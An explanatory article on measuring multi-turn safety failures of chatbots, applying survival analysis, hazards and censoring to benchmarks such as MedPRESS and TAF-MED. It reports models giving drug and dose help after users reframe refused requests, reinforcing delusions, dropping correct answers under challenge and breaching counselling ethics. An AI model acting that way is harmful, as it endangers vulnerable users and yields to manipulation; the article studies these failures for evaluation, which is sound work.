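Failures cluster whenever some conversations are riskier than others, even if one failure never leads to another. Suppose GPT-5.4-Mini had no chance of failing in half of its conversations and a 43.8% chance of failing on each reply in the other half. Its per-turn rate would still be 21.9%. Almost every conversation in the risky half would contain a failure, so 47.2% of all conversations would. That is close to the observed 50.3%, whereas equal risk in every conversation would give 70.9%. If turns are independent within each conversation and the average per-turn rate is fixed, differences in risk between conversations of equal length can only lower the chance of at least one failure, because extra risk adds little in a conversation that was already likely to contain one.

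The broad subject of the conversation explains almost none of the clustering in GPT-5.4-Mini's failures. The model's per-turn failure rate was 19.1% on medication, 22.5% on self-care and 24.0% on worrying symptoms. Applying the independence formula to each group separately and averaging the results gives 70.7%, barely below the 70.9% from applying it to the overall rate. Any differences in risk large enough to explain the clustering must therefore lie within those groups, for example between individual cases or prompts.

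Each model's figures pool all four prompts, and pooling itself creates clustering. For example, if a model fails independently on 60% of replies under one prompt and 10% under another, its pooled failure rate is 35%. The formula then gives an 88.4% chance of at least one failure in a five-turn conversation, but the true chance is 70.0%.

Llama-3.2-3B seems to be an example of this. Joy and Farhan report how many turns each model got through before its first failure, scoring a conversation with no failure as 5. In the medication dialogues, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 1.53 with the plain prompt, which means at most 31% of conversations had no failure, and 4.62 with the added instruction, which means at least 62% had none. Over all three subjects, the instruction raised its average from 1.4 to 4.3 turns, compared with a rise from 2.0 to 3.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt made more difference to Llama-3.2-3B,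 and this probably explains part of the gap between the two models' conversation rates. The size of that part is unknown because the published tables break down the two rates by model and by prompt but not by both together.

A deployed chatbot normally runs under one prompt at a time, so a figure pooled over four prompts may not describe any actual product. A developer who has settled on a prompt should look at the results for that prompt alone.

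Clustering can also arise because one failure makes the next more likely. Munnangi and Savage (2026), in *ThReadMed-QA*, looked for this by giving five models 238 threads of real patients' questions from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. GPT-4o graded the replies against physicians' answers. GPT-5 gave a wrong reply 38.6% of the time when its previous one had been wrong, and 6.3% of the time when it had been fully correct. For the other four models, the rates were 35% to 44% after a wrong reply and 8% to 22% after a fully correct one.

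The sixfold difference for GPT-5 somewhat exaggerates the clustering because it leaves out what happened after partially correct replies, which made up 47.5% of the model's answers. The wrong-answer rate after a wrong reply was about 3.4 times GPT-5's overall rate of 11.3%.

Munnangi and Savage describe the pattern as errors cascading through the conversation, but it could also arise if some patients' problems were simply harder than others. The researchers tested how much the models' own earlier answers mattered by replacing them with the physicians' answers and having each model continue from there. If earlier mistakes were the main problem, this should have helped, but GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B got worse, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly improved, by a small amount.

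This is some evidence against cascading errors, but it isn't strong. The physicians' answers averaged 62 words and GPT-5's 386, so the replacement also removed a lot of material that the model could have built on. The result is also an average over all threads, most of which may have had no earlier mistake to repair, so a benefit in the few that did could easily be too small to see in the average.

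Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of earlier errors more directly. They had models keep a running total over many turns, looking up each number in a supplied list. They planted different proportions of wrong answers in the history and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more the models made, which showed that earlier errors caused later ones. Models that reason before they answer were largely unaffected. Keeping a running total is very different from giving medical advice, but the experiment shows that errors can cluster because of earlier errors in the conversation as well as because of its subject. Most of the models in *MedPRESS* ran with their reasoning switched off, so they may have been prone to the same effect.

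Failures also cluster in newer, stronger models. *CLASHarness* (2026) tests models on computer tasks, each with several checks on the result. GPT-6 Astra passed 66.7% of individual checks and passed every check on 28.7% of tasks, about twice the 13.8% expected if failures were independent. These are checks on one task rather than turns in a chat, but the arithmetic is the same.

Later failures in a conversation may occur because earlier errors spread or because the conversation was hard from the start. The any-failure probability for a given set of transcripts is the same either way, but the cause matters to a developer trying to reduce failures. Preventing the first failure also prevents some later ones only if errors spread.

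### Long conversations and repeated failures

The chance of at least one failure never falls as the same conversations continue, because a later turn can't undo an earlier failure. If every reply carries some minimum risk, this chance approaches 100%. At a constant, independent risk of 0.1% per reply, it passes 50% at 693 turns. If some conversations carry no risk, the chance across all conversations levels off at the share that carry some risk.

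When per-turn failure rates are high, the chance of at least one failure soon stops distinguishing between models. After five turns, 13 of the 20 models in *MedPRESS* had a more than 90% chance of having failed at least once, although their per-turn rates ranged from 46.2% to 67.9%.

A chatbot can also seem to handle long conversations badly when its risk of failure per turn is constant. *Mind the Goal* (Piskala, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an any-failure measure for AIDA, Amazon's chatbot for its own employees. It divides each conversation into goals, such as finding out about a policy or applying for leave, and counts a goal as failed if any turn devoted to it fails. AIDA succeeded on 78% of all goals but only 66% of those that took two or more turns. Piskala and colleagues conclude that conversational complexity makes failure more likely. It may, but if each turn had an independent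 19% risk of failure, 34% of two-turn goals would fail, so the drop to 66% doesn't show that later turns are harder.

The any-failure probability also does not reflect how many failures a conversation contains. In *MedPRESS*, 1,376 conversations failed on all five turns and 2,773 failed only on the last, but each counts as one failed conversation. The measure can therefore miss part of an improvement. Adding the instruction to the plain prompt lowered the per-turn rate over all models by 24%, from 58.0% to 43.9%, but lowered the any-failure probability by only 16%, from 92.9% to 77.8%. The rest of the improvement came from a drop in the average number of failures per failed conversation, from 3.1 to 2.8.

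The measure also gives a chatbot no credit for recovering. For AIDA, a goal counts as failed even if the employee rephrases the question and gets the right answer, on the grounds that the first answer should have been right. As alternatives, Piskala and colleagues mention giving partial credit for successful turns or judging only the final turn. Judging only the final turn in *MedPRESS* would lower the failure rate from 86.8% to 75.7%. In the 11% of conversations that would no longer count as failures, the chatbot supported the patient's unsafe belief at least once, but not in the final turn.

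## Hazard and survival curves over turns

Over ten turns, a conversation that fails at turn 1 and one that first fails at turn 10 count the same towards the any-failure probability, although the second user gets nine acceptable replies first. Testers can account for timing with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen, such as a patient's death or a machine's breakdown. In a chat, the event is the first failure, and time is measured in turns.

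Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, apply these methods to chatbots whose users dispute a correct answer. If *T* is the turn of the first failure, the *hazard* at turn *t* is:

*h*(*t*) = probability that *T* = *t*, given that *T* ≥ *t*

To estimate it, a tester divides the number of first failures at turn *t* by the number of conversations that reached that turn without one. *Survival*, *S*(*t*), is the probability that a conversation is still free of failure after turn *t*. Such a conversation must have got through turn 1, then turn 2, and so on, so:

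*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*))

*Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, a tutorial for medical researchers, gives the example of an intensive-care patient whose chance of surviving three days is the product of the chances of surviving each day.

The probability of at least one failure over *t* turns is 1 − *S*(*t*), where *S*(*t*) is the product of (1 − hazard) over those turns. If the hazard is the same *p* at every turn, this becomes the independence formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ. The product is exact even when failures cluster, because each turn's hazard comes only from conversations that had no earlier failure, so it already reflects whatever that implies about their risk.

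### Conversations that end before they fail

Many conversations end without a failure because the user leaves or the test stops. The tester then knows only that any first failure would have come later. Statisticians call this *censoring*. The Kaplan–Meier method (1958) includes a censored conversation in the hazard for every turn it reached and drops it afterwards. *Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay* gives the number at risk as the previous number minus the cases that had the event and the cases that were censored.

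Suppose a tester has ten conversations and stops each one at its first failure or after turn 4, whichever comes first.

| Turn | At risk | First failures | Hazard | Ended without failure | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1/10 = 10% | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2/8 = 25% | 2 | 90% × 75% = 67.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 = 25% | 1 | 67.5% × 75% = 50.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 = 50% | 1 | 50.6% × 50% = 25.3% |

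The estimated chance of a failure within four turns is 74.7%. Counting five failures in ten conversations gives 50%, which is right only if the four that ended early would have stayed clean through turn 4. Leaving those four out gives five failures in six conversations, or 83%, which is too high because it excludes the clean turns they completed.

The estimate for turn 4 depends on only two conversations. Survival would have stayed at 50.6% if neither had failed and dropped to zero if both had. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* recommends showing the number at risk below the curve, and suggests cutting the curve off where fewer than five patients remain in any group. By that rule, this curve should stop after turn 2.

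The method also assumes that conversations that ended would have been as likely to fail in later turns as those that continued. This is doubtful for real chats, because people may leave when they have what they need or when the replies start to go wrong. Dropout can also be related to risk when users are simulated. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for AI companions, attempted 52,000 dialogues with Gemini 3.8 Flash playing the user. Gemini's safety filter cut 819 of them short, and *CompanionSafe* excluded these from its failure rates. The filter stopped 0.9% of the one-turn dialogues and 2.0% of the seven-turn ones, and it probably stopped the more dangerous ones. The effect here is small, because the seven-turn failure rate would rise by at most two percentage points even if every missing dialogue had failed. The error could be much larger in live traffic, where most conversations end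 after a few turns.

### Three turns of TAF-MED

Every conversation in *TAF-MED* lasts three turns, so there is no early censoring, and survival is the share of conversations that have not yet failed. In each of the 500 scenarios, the user first describes a serious illness, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, and asks for help treating it with medication, without a doctor. In two follow-up messages, the user tries to get the same help in other ways, for example by asking hypothetically, on behalf of someone else, or about doses. Physicians reviewed all the scenarios. All eight models received the same user messages regardless of their replies, but each model's context included its own earlier answers.

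A reply fails if it gives practical help with the plan, such as by recommending a drug or a dose, even if it also tells the user to see a doctor. A reply that mentions relevant medicines but doesn't recommend any falls into a middle category, "leaky", and is not counted as a failure in the main results.

| Turn | Turn-specific failure rate | Conversations at risk | First failures | Hazard | Survival |
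|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 4,000 | 1,054 | 26.4% | 73.7% |
| 2 | 63.0% | 2,946 | 1,585 | 53.8% | 34.0% |
| 3 | 53.1% | 1,361 | 225 | 16.5% | 28.4% |

The results are almost the same for the 2,915 conversations that began with a fully safe reply rather than a leaky one. Of these, 1,565 (53.7%) first failed at turn 2, and 224 of the remaining 1,350 (16.6%) first failed at turn 3. *TAF-MED* calls the combined share that failed, 61.4%, the "collapse rate".

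At turn 3, more than half of all replies failed, but a conversation that was still clean had only about a one in six chance of failing. Of the 2,122 unsafe third replies, 1,897 came in conversations that had already failed at least once. The turn-specific rate is an average over conversations with and without an earlier failure:

turn-specific rate = *S*(*t* − 1) × *h*(*t*) + (1 − *S*(*t* − 1)) × *r*(*t*)

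where *r*(*t*) is the failure rate at turn *t* among conversations that have failed before. At turn 3, this is 34.0% × 16.5% + 66.0% × 71.9%, or 53.1%. Someone who wants to know how many third replies are dangerous needs the 53.1%. Someone deciding whether to trust the next reply in a conversation that has gone well so far needs the 16.5%.

Turn-specific rates alone give little information about the hazard after turn 1. With 26.4% of first replies and 63.0% of second replies failing, the hazard at turn 2 could be anywhere from 49.8% to 85.6%. At turn 3 it could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the unsafe third replies might all have come in conversations that had already failed, or every conversation that had not yet failed might have failed then.

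The two measures also differed widely in *MedPRESS*, where 75.7% of fifth replies failed. Of the 9,086 conversations that reached turn 5 without a failure, 2,773 failed there, a hazard of 30.5%.

The hazard at a turn also depends on what the user asks at that turn. In *TAF-MED*, when the first reply was safe, the second failed 79.9% of the time if the follow-up appealed to what other people do, and 21.5% of the time if it was about getting medicine from a pharmacy.

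Like the any-failure probability, a survival curve can't show recovery. *TAF-MED* continued every conversation to turn 3, even after an unsafe reply, and 495 of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply (19.6%) had a safe third one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned to a safe reply in 106 of 202 such conversations, while Llama 4 Maverick did so in 16 of 417. Recovery here means only that the third reply was safe, not that the model took back the advice in its second reply, which the user may already be following.

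### Models with different hazards

The pooled hazards combine eight very different models, and by turn 3 the three safest account for most of the conversations still at risk. Counts of each model's three-turn sequences in *TAF-MED* give a separate set of hazards for each model, shown here for six of the eight.

| Model | Hazard at turn 1 | Hazard at turn 2 | Hazard at turn 3 | Survival after turn 3 |
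|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 21.6% | 3.6% | 64.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 43.8% | 8.4% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 63.1% | 21.3% | 19.2% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 66.5% | 46.8% | 13.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 67.1% | 36.5% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 88.9% | 65.9% | 2.8% |

Four of the 28 pairs of models change order between the first-turn failure rate and the collapse rate, which is the share of conversations that began safely but later failed. DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro each do better than GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick on the first reply and worse afterwards. A single-turn test would make Gemini look much safer than Llama, because it failed on fewer than half as many first replies, but its collapse rate was 96.2%, against 79.5% for Llama. The reversal between DeepSeek and Llama is uncertain, because their collapse rates are close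 (81.9% and 79.5%) and their confidence intervals overlap widely.

Comparing hazards after turn 1 is also not quite fair, because the remaining scenarios differ between models. At turn 2, Llama had 225 conversations still at risk and Gemini had 371. If Llama had already failed its hardest scenarios, the remaining ones would have been easier for it than average. *TAF-MED* suggests that future tests give every model the same safe first reply and measure what it does next.

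A related weakness of the collapse rate is that it leaves out every conversation that started badly, which is 56% of Llama's conversations. Llama's collapse rate is slightly lower than DeepSeek's, but its any-failure probability is higher, at 90.6% against 86.6%. Li and colleagues likewise keep only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. That suits their question of how long a model sticks to a right answer under pressure, but the result would be misleading as an overall measure of reliability, since a model that is often wrong from the start could still score well.

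### Longer curves

*SaFeR-Steer* plots Kaplan–Meier curves for two small Qwen models before and after its safety training. Early censoring makes a large difference here, unlike in *TAF-MED*, because many of the 3,227 test dialogues end early without a failure. The dialogues last between one and ten turns, with an average of 6.3.

Before training, the smaller model completed 17.9% of dialogues without an unsafe reply, but its estimated survival after turn 8 was 6.0%. If both figures use the same definition of failure, most of the gap is probably due to short dialogues that ended without an unsafe reply. Those dialogues count as successes in the 17.9%, whereas the 6.0% is an estimate of how many dialogues would have no unsafe reply through turn 8 if they all lasted that long.

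After training, the two figures were almost identical, at 67.8% and 67.7%. If the hazard had been constant and the curve had reached the same height at turn 8, at least 73% of dialogues would have had no failure, because many are shorter than eight turns. The trained model's remaining failures therefore probably came early, before many dialogues had ended. It failed on the final turn in only 2.6% of dialogues, down from 55.7% before training. *SaFeR-Steer* describes the training as shifting failures to later turns or avoiding them, and these figures are more consistent with avoiding failures than with delaying them.

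The height of the curve depends on the cut-off for failure. A reply that refuses without offering an alternative scores only 1, below the usual cut-off of 2, so some of the failures are curt refusals. At that cut-off, estimated survival through turn 10 was 4% before training and 71% after. If only negative scores count as failures, which limits them to replies with risky content, the figures become 9% and 80%. If anything short of a perfect score counts, they become 2% and 42%. Training raises survival a great deal under each definition. In *TAF-MED*, counting leaky replies as failures lowers survival after turn 3 from 28.4% to 21.4%.

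Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, followed models for 20 steps in a version of the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment on whether children can wait for a larger treat. At each step, the model could keep waiting for two marshmallows or eat one, which ended the run and counted as a failure. The team ran eight models 84,540 times, varying the persona the model had to play, whether it could see what others chose, and whether it had to question itself before deciding. In 82.4% of runs, the model waited to the end.

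The hazard curves had three shapes. GPT-4o-mini's hazard was low and nearly flat, with occasional late spikes under some personas. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's hazard was highest in the first two or three steps and then fell. Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small-2505 had two peaks, one at the start and another from about step 14. A five-step test would catch most failures in a model like Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, but a ten-step test would miss the second peak in the two-peaked models.

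These shapes may not carry over to ordinary chats. The models answered the same question at every step with no user arguing back, and giving in meant taking a smaller reward and harmed no one. All eight are also well behind current models. The experiment still shows that the hazard measured over the first few steps can be a poor predictor of the hazard at later steps.

### What a single number leaves out

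Since whole curves are awkward to compare, testers usually reduce them to one number. The *median time to failure* is the first turn by which at least half of conversations have failed. In *TAF-MED* it is turn 2 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although 41.2% of Opus's conversations finished without a failure and only 2.8% of Gemini's did. Grok 4.3 has no median within the test because fewer than half of its conversations failed. That is normally true of any chatbot good enough to release, so the median is of little use for everyday failures.

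Testers can calculate the *mean turn of first failure* whenever at least one conversation fails, but they typically use only the failed conversations. *When Support Crosses the Line* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,058 Chinese-language scenarios in which a simulated user pushes for a breach of professional ethics in mental health support. Each conversation stopped at the first violation or after 15 turns, so researchers can measure hazards from the results but not recovery.

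Three of the nine models have almost the same mean turn of first failure, although the share of scenarios with a failure ranges from 31% to 72% among them. The last column of the table includes the conversations that never failed. It gives the average number of clean turns before the first failure, counting 15 for a conversation with no failure. Statisticians call this a *restricted mean*, and it equals the sum of the survival probabilities for all the turns in the test.

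| Model | Scenarios with a failure | Mean turn of first failure | Average clean turns, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.0% | 4.34 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8% | 4.20 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71.6% | 4.31 | 6.6 |

For GPT-5.5, the calculation is 31.0% × 3.34 + 69.0% × 15, because a first failure at turn 4.34 follows 3.34 clean turns.

The mean turn of first failure can rank models in the wrong order because it leaves out conversations with no failure. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026), 50 simulated psychiatric patients talked to each of three models for up to 20 turns. When the patients followed a planned escalation, Grok-3 first failed at turn 8.69 on average and DeepSeek-Chat at turn 9.14, which makes Grok-3 look slightly worse. But Grok-3 failed in 78% of its conversations and DeepSeek-Chat in 98%. Across all conversations, Grok-3 averaged 10.4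 clean turns before any failure and DeepSeek-Chat averaged 8.4.

*Survival at a fixed turn* includes every conversation but ignores when the failures happened. Cheng and colleagues also tested patients who adapted their pressure to the model's last reply. Across all three models, 12% of conversations survived 20 turns with these patients, and 12.7% did with the planned escalation. But the first failure came at turn 4.64 on average with the adaptive patients, compared with 9.21 with the planned escalation. The restricted mean reflects this difference, at 5.6 clean turns compared with 9.7.

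The ranking of models can also depend on which turn is chosen. In *TAF-MED*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's survival after turn 1 is 74.2% and Llama 4 Maverick's is 45.0%, but after turn 2 Llama leads by 14.8% to 8.2%. The restricted mean doesn't resolve this, because it reduces the whole curve to one average. Gemini ranks higher on that measure, with 0.85 clean turns out of three to Llama's 0.69, even though fewer of its conversations finish without a failure.

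Reporting more than one summary statistic makes errors easier to spot. Bogdanov and colleagues report a median of about 17 steps among the runs that failed and a restricted mean of 16.47 steps over all runs. The 82.4% of runs that lasted all 20 steps would alone contribute 16.48 steps to that mean, slightly more than the reported value even before the failed runs are counted. If half the failures had come at step 17 or later, the mean would have been close to 18 or higher. The median of 17 also fits poorly with the 6.2% of all runs, about a third of the failures, that ended at the first step. The reported median may be an average of medians from the different experimental conditions, with the runs that never failed included.

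When failures are very rare, the restricted mean stops being informative too. Suppose 1% of conversations fail within 15 turns. If those conversations first fail at turn 5 on average, the restricted mean is 14.89 clean turns, and if they first fail at turn 12 on average, it is 14.96. The two means are nearly the same, but a five-turn test might find almost nothing in the second case. A table of conversations at risk and first failures at each turn is then more useful than any single summary.

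## Why risk seems to rise or fall as a conversation goes on

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) recounts that Microsoft temporarily capped the length of chats with its Bing chatbot after finding that longer ones were more likely to stray from the intended tone. A cap reduces risk only if length itself raises it. If risk rises because users bring up more dangerous subjects later on, they may bring them up in the next chat instead.

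The curve alone can't settle the matter. Each explanation below needs a different test.

| Hazard | Possible cause | A way to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Accumulated context makes the model less careful | Put the same request after short and long histories |
| Rises | The test script escalates | Shuffle the messages or hold their severity constant |
| Rises | Users raise riskier subjects later | Compare equally risky messages at early and late turns |
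| Rises | Low-risk conversations end sooner | Run every conversation to the same length |
| Falls | The model settles into safer behavior | Put the same request after short and long histories |
| Falls | Fragile conversations fail first | Continue conversations after a failure |

Several causes can operate at once, and a flat hazard may hide a rise and a fall that cancel out.

### Messages that change over the conversation

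In *MedPRESS*, the user pressed harder as the conversation got longer, so either the pressure or the length could explain the high failure rates at the end. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) has a similar problem because its simulated user keeps pursuing requests that the model has refused. On one prompt, the share of safe replies from GPT-OSS-20B fell from 46% at the 11th message to 28% at the latest point sampled.

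That study also graded the simulated user's messages. After the first 30 to 40 messages in a conversation, about half or more of the user's messages were still safe for much of the remaining conversation, while the model's replies were less safe and got worse near the end. More dangerous user messages therefore probably don't explain the whole decline, although a user can add pressure without any single message being dangerous.

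An escalating script can also make failures rarer. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write 2,160 scenarios for *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, in which a user's condition worsens over three to five stages, from early signs to acute crisis. They sent the same user messages to four models, and a grader judged each reply without seeing the earlier conversation. The share of GPT-5's replies judged harmful fell from 20.8% at stage 1 to 6.9% at stage 4.

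Every conversation ran to the end whatever the model replied, so this fall can't be explained by failure-prone conversations dropping out. The researchers suggest that models handle explicit crises better than early warning signs. If so, GPT-5 did better mainly because the later messages were easier to recognize as dangerous, though the conversation history may have helped too.

The mix of scenarios can also change between stages. In Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' study, only the homicide scenarios have a fifth stage. Gemma 3's harmful replies rose from 31.7% at stage 4 to 47.7% at stage 5, which they describe as degradation in extreme crises. But Gemma averaged 60.9% across all stages of the homicide scenarios, so it did better at stage 5 than it had earlier in the same conversations. Sao10K Euryale, a model popular for role-play, got worse. At stage 5, 86.5% of its replies were harmful,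 compared with 77.4% across all stages of the homicide scenarios.

In real chats, users choose when to raise a risky subject, so a model's overall failure rate can rise during a conversation even if it handles risky messages as well as before. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto et al., 2026) reviews case reports of people who developed delusions while using chatbots. Many of these people began with practical questions and moved on to personal or philosophical ones. Suppose a model fails on 2% of risky messages throughout a conversation. If risky messages make up 1% of all messages early on and 5% later, its overall failure rate rises from 0.02% to 0.1%.

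### Fragile conversations fail first

The pooled hazard can fall even if no conversation becomes safer. Suppose 10% of conversations are fragile, with a 50% chance of failure at every turn, and the other 90% have a 1% chance at every turn. At turn 1, the pooled hazard is 10% × 50% + 90% × 1%, or 5.9%. Half of the fragile conversations fail at that turn, so they make up only 5.3% of those still at risk at turn 2, and 2.8% at turn 3. The pooled hazard falls to 3.6% and then 2.4%, and approaches 1% as fewer fragile conversations remain.

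Statisticians call hidden differences in risk *frailty*. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) shows how such differences can mislead people who study populations. One of its examples is released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. The rate may fall because people reform, but it would also fall if some prisoners were never going to reoffend and the rest did so at a constant rate.

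If each conversation's own hazard is constant and none ends early, this kind of selection can lower the pooled hazard but not raise it, so any rise is due to chance. A rising hazard in a fixed-length test is therefore good evidence that later turns were riskier for at least some conversations. A falling hazard is harder to interpret, because the pooled hazard can fall even while the risk in every conversation grows. If every hazard in the example grew by a tenth at each turn, the pooled hazard would still fall, from 5.9% to 4.0% to 2.7%.

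Continuing conversations after they fail helps show whether the hazard is falling because fragile conversations have dropped out. In the original example, the fragile conversations would still be included, so the turn-specific rate would stay at 5.9% while the hazard fell. In *TAF-MED*, the hazard fell much more steeply between turns 2 and 3 than the turn-specific rate did, so the loss of fragile conversations may explain much of the hazard's fall. But a gap between the two measures also appears if one failure makes the next more likely. A tester could rule that out by replacing each failing reply with a safe one before continuing.

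### Users who leave

In live traffic, users who leave may face a different risk from those who stay, which would violate the Kaplan–Meier assumption that the two risks are the same. Statisticians call this *informative censoring*, and it biases the estimated hazard.

Morrin notes that chatbots often refuse abruptly when users raise subjects such as suicide, and warns that too many safety interruptions may lead users to disengage. Suppose 100 conversations are free of failure after turn 1, and the model has refused a request in 40 of them. Half of those 40 users leave. Of the 20 who stay and persist with the request, 4 get an unsafe reply at turn 2, as do 3 of the 60 users who were not refused. Seven of the 80 remaining conversations therefore fail at turn 2, an estimated hazard of 8.8%.

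If the 20 users who left had stayed and pressed just as hard, another 4 would have got an unsafe reply, and the hazard would have been 11/100, or 11%. The 8.8% therefore underestimates the risk when everyone persists. The count of 7 failures among the 100 conversations correctly describes what actually happened.

The opposite error arises when users leave once they have what they wanted. Suppose half of conversations are simple, with a 0.1% risk at each turn, and half are difficult, with a 1% risk. If 50% of the remaining simple conversations end after each turn but only 10% of the difficult ones do, the pooled hazard rises from 0.55% to 0.68% to 0.78% over three turns, even though no conversation has become riskier. A rising hazard in live traffic is therefore weaker evidence that risk grows within conversations than a rising hazard in a fixed-length test.

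The hazard counts only first failures, so users who leave because of a failure don't distort it if the grader caught that failure. Their leaving lowers turn-specific rates at later turns if their conversations would have been likely to fail again. A cap that stops every conversation at the same turn doesn't cause this bias before that turn, because it ends safe and risky conversations alike.

### Time-to-Inconsistency

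In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, released in October 2025, Li and colleagues tried to explain the hazard by measuring how much the user's messages changed. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 700 questions, and the user challenged each correct first answer up to eight times. The data cover 36,951 turns.

Li and colleagues converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the distance between consecutive messages. Abrupt changes raised the hazard sharply, with an estimated hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. Greater cumulative change, the running total of the distances, went with a lower hazard. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models adapt in conversations that survive several shifts.

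A change here means a switch from one kind of challenge to another. Every conversation stays on its original question, and the challenges follow eight fixed templates, from "Are you sure?" to an insult. Some of the apparent effect of abrupt change could come from the templates themselves, if the ones that differ most from the others are also the most persuasive.

Survivor selection could make cumulative change look protective. Suppose half of conversations are fragile and fail 60% of the time after an abrupt change and 20% after a mild one, while the sturdy half fail 6% and 2% of the time. Half of each group first gets an abrupt change and the other half a mild one, and then all the surviving conversations get a mild change. At this second change, 7.4% of the conversations that survived an abrupt change fail, compared with 10.1% of those that survived a mild one. The conversations with more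 accumulated change have a lower hazard only because the abrupt change had already removed more of the fragile ones.

Comparing conversations at the same turn doesn't solve this problem, as the example shows. Li and colleagues made such comparisons with a Cox model, a standard method in survival analysis, so selection could have affected their result.

Cumulative change grows with turn number, which could by itself make it look protective in Li and colleagues' second analysis. The total starts at zero and can only increase, so a conversation that first fails at turn 2 has had one change by then, while one that lasts eight turns has had seven. The Cox model allows for this, but they also used an accelerated failure time model, which predicts the turn of first failure from summaries of each conversation. In that model, cumulative change lengthened the time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6,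 and they took this as evidence that the protective effect was not a statistical artifact.

The paper doesn't specify whether the summaries stop at the first failure. If they do, longer conversations will automatically have larger totals. If the model also includes the average change per message, both main findings could follow from arithmetic, because the total is the average multiplied by the number of changes. For a given average, a higher total means a longer conversation, and for a given total, a higher average means a shorter one. Cumulative change would then look protective and abrupt change harmful, even if neither had any effect.

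The paper's evidence doesn't establish that accumulated change protects a model. One passage describes the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative change as the high-risk group, with a median survival of 4.2 turns, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group. A better test would give models prepared histories with different amounts of change, in which the answer had stayed correct throughout, and then make the same challenge in each.

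The measurements may still help predict failure even if they do not cause it. Li and colleagues used their second model to build a monitor that estimates the risk of failure in the next two turns. On 140 past conversations, it gave a warning before the failure in 76% of the 88 that failed, and a false alarm in 19% of the 52 that did not.

### The same request at different depths

A tester can isolate the effect of depth by placing the same request after histories of different lengths, so that no conversations drop out and the request doesn't escalate. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) used this method on models that could use tools such as email and bank accounts. It placed each of 400 harmful requests after 0 to 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking a balance.

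All seven models were safer after 20 tasks than at the start. The safest, Gemma4-26B, acted safely on 82.9% of the requests at the start and 91.8% after 20 tasks. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.7% to 57.8%, and more than half of that gain came after a single task. Survivor selection can't explain these gains, because Sun and colleagues tried every request at every depth.

They then replaced parts of the conversation history to see which parts affected safety. Llama-3.3-70B's safety rose 38 percentage points after 20 real tasks and 33 after 20 empty exchanges, but only 2 when random text replaced the user's task requests. Qwen3-30B's safety rose 20 points after real tasks but fell 10 after empty exchanges. On average, the task requests contributed more to safety than the models' own replies did. All seven models were open-weight and were doing tasks with tools, so these results may not apply to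 long personal conversations with a chatbot.

In conversations about delusions, longer conversation histories have made some models worse and others better. Nicholls and colleagues gave five models the same 12 messages with no history, after the first 50 turns of a prepared conversation, and after all 116 turns. In the prepared conversation, a researcher played a user who came to believe that reality was a simulation, and GPT-5 wrote the replies.

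Human raters scored the new replies from 0 to 3 for risky behavior, such as accepting the delusion as true. GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.77 to 1.50 to 2.12 as the history got longer. But with the longer histories, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did more to protect the user, for example by challenging the delusion or recommending outside help. Because the delusion deepened as the conversation went on, the experiment measures the effect of this particular history, not of length alone.

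In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real chats from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. They took excerpts of up to 20 messages and added earlier messages from the same conversation. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies without them and 41.1% with 350 added messages.

Only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, and those conversations may have been harder cases from the start. Moore and colleagues also plot results for a uniform sample, which should reduce this problem. The added messages also contain many harmful replies from earlier models, so the researchers adjusted for how often those replies showed the behavior being measured. After this adjustment, each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusion-related behavior by about 4 percentage points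 and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points. The effect on sycophancy was not distinguishable from zero.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of its content. They gave five models tasks such as coding and math, with the requirements spread over several messages. They then replayed the user's messages but replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged". On 264 conversations, this raised the average final score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the word to match the length of each original reply, the gain was 0.068, so the improvement came from removing what the model had written, not from shortening the history.

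The average gain across all 2,973 replayed conversations was smaller, at 0.027. The scores measure task performance, so the effect on safety failures might differ.

### The same length with different content

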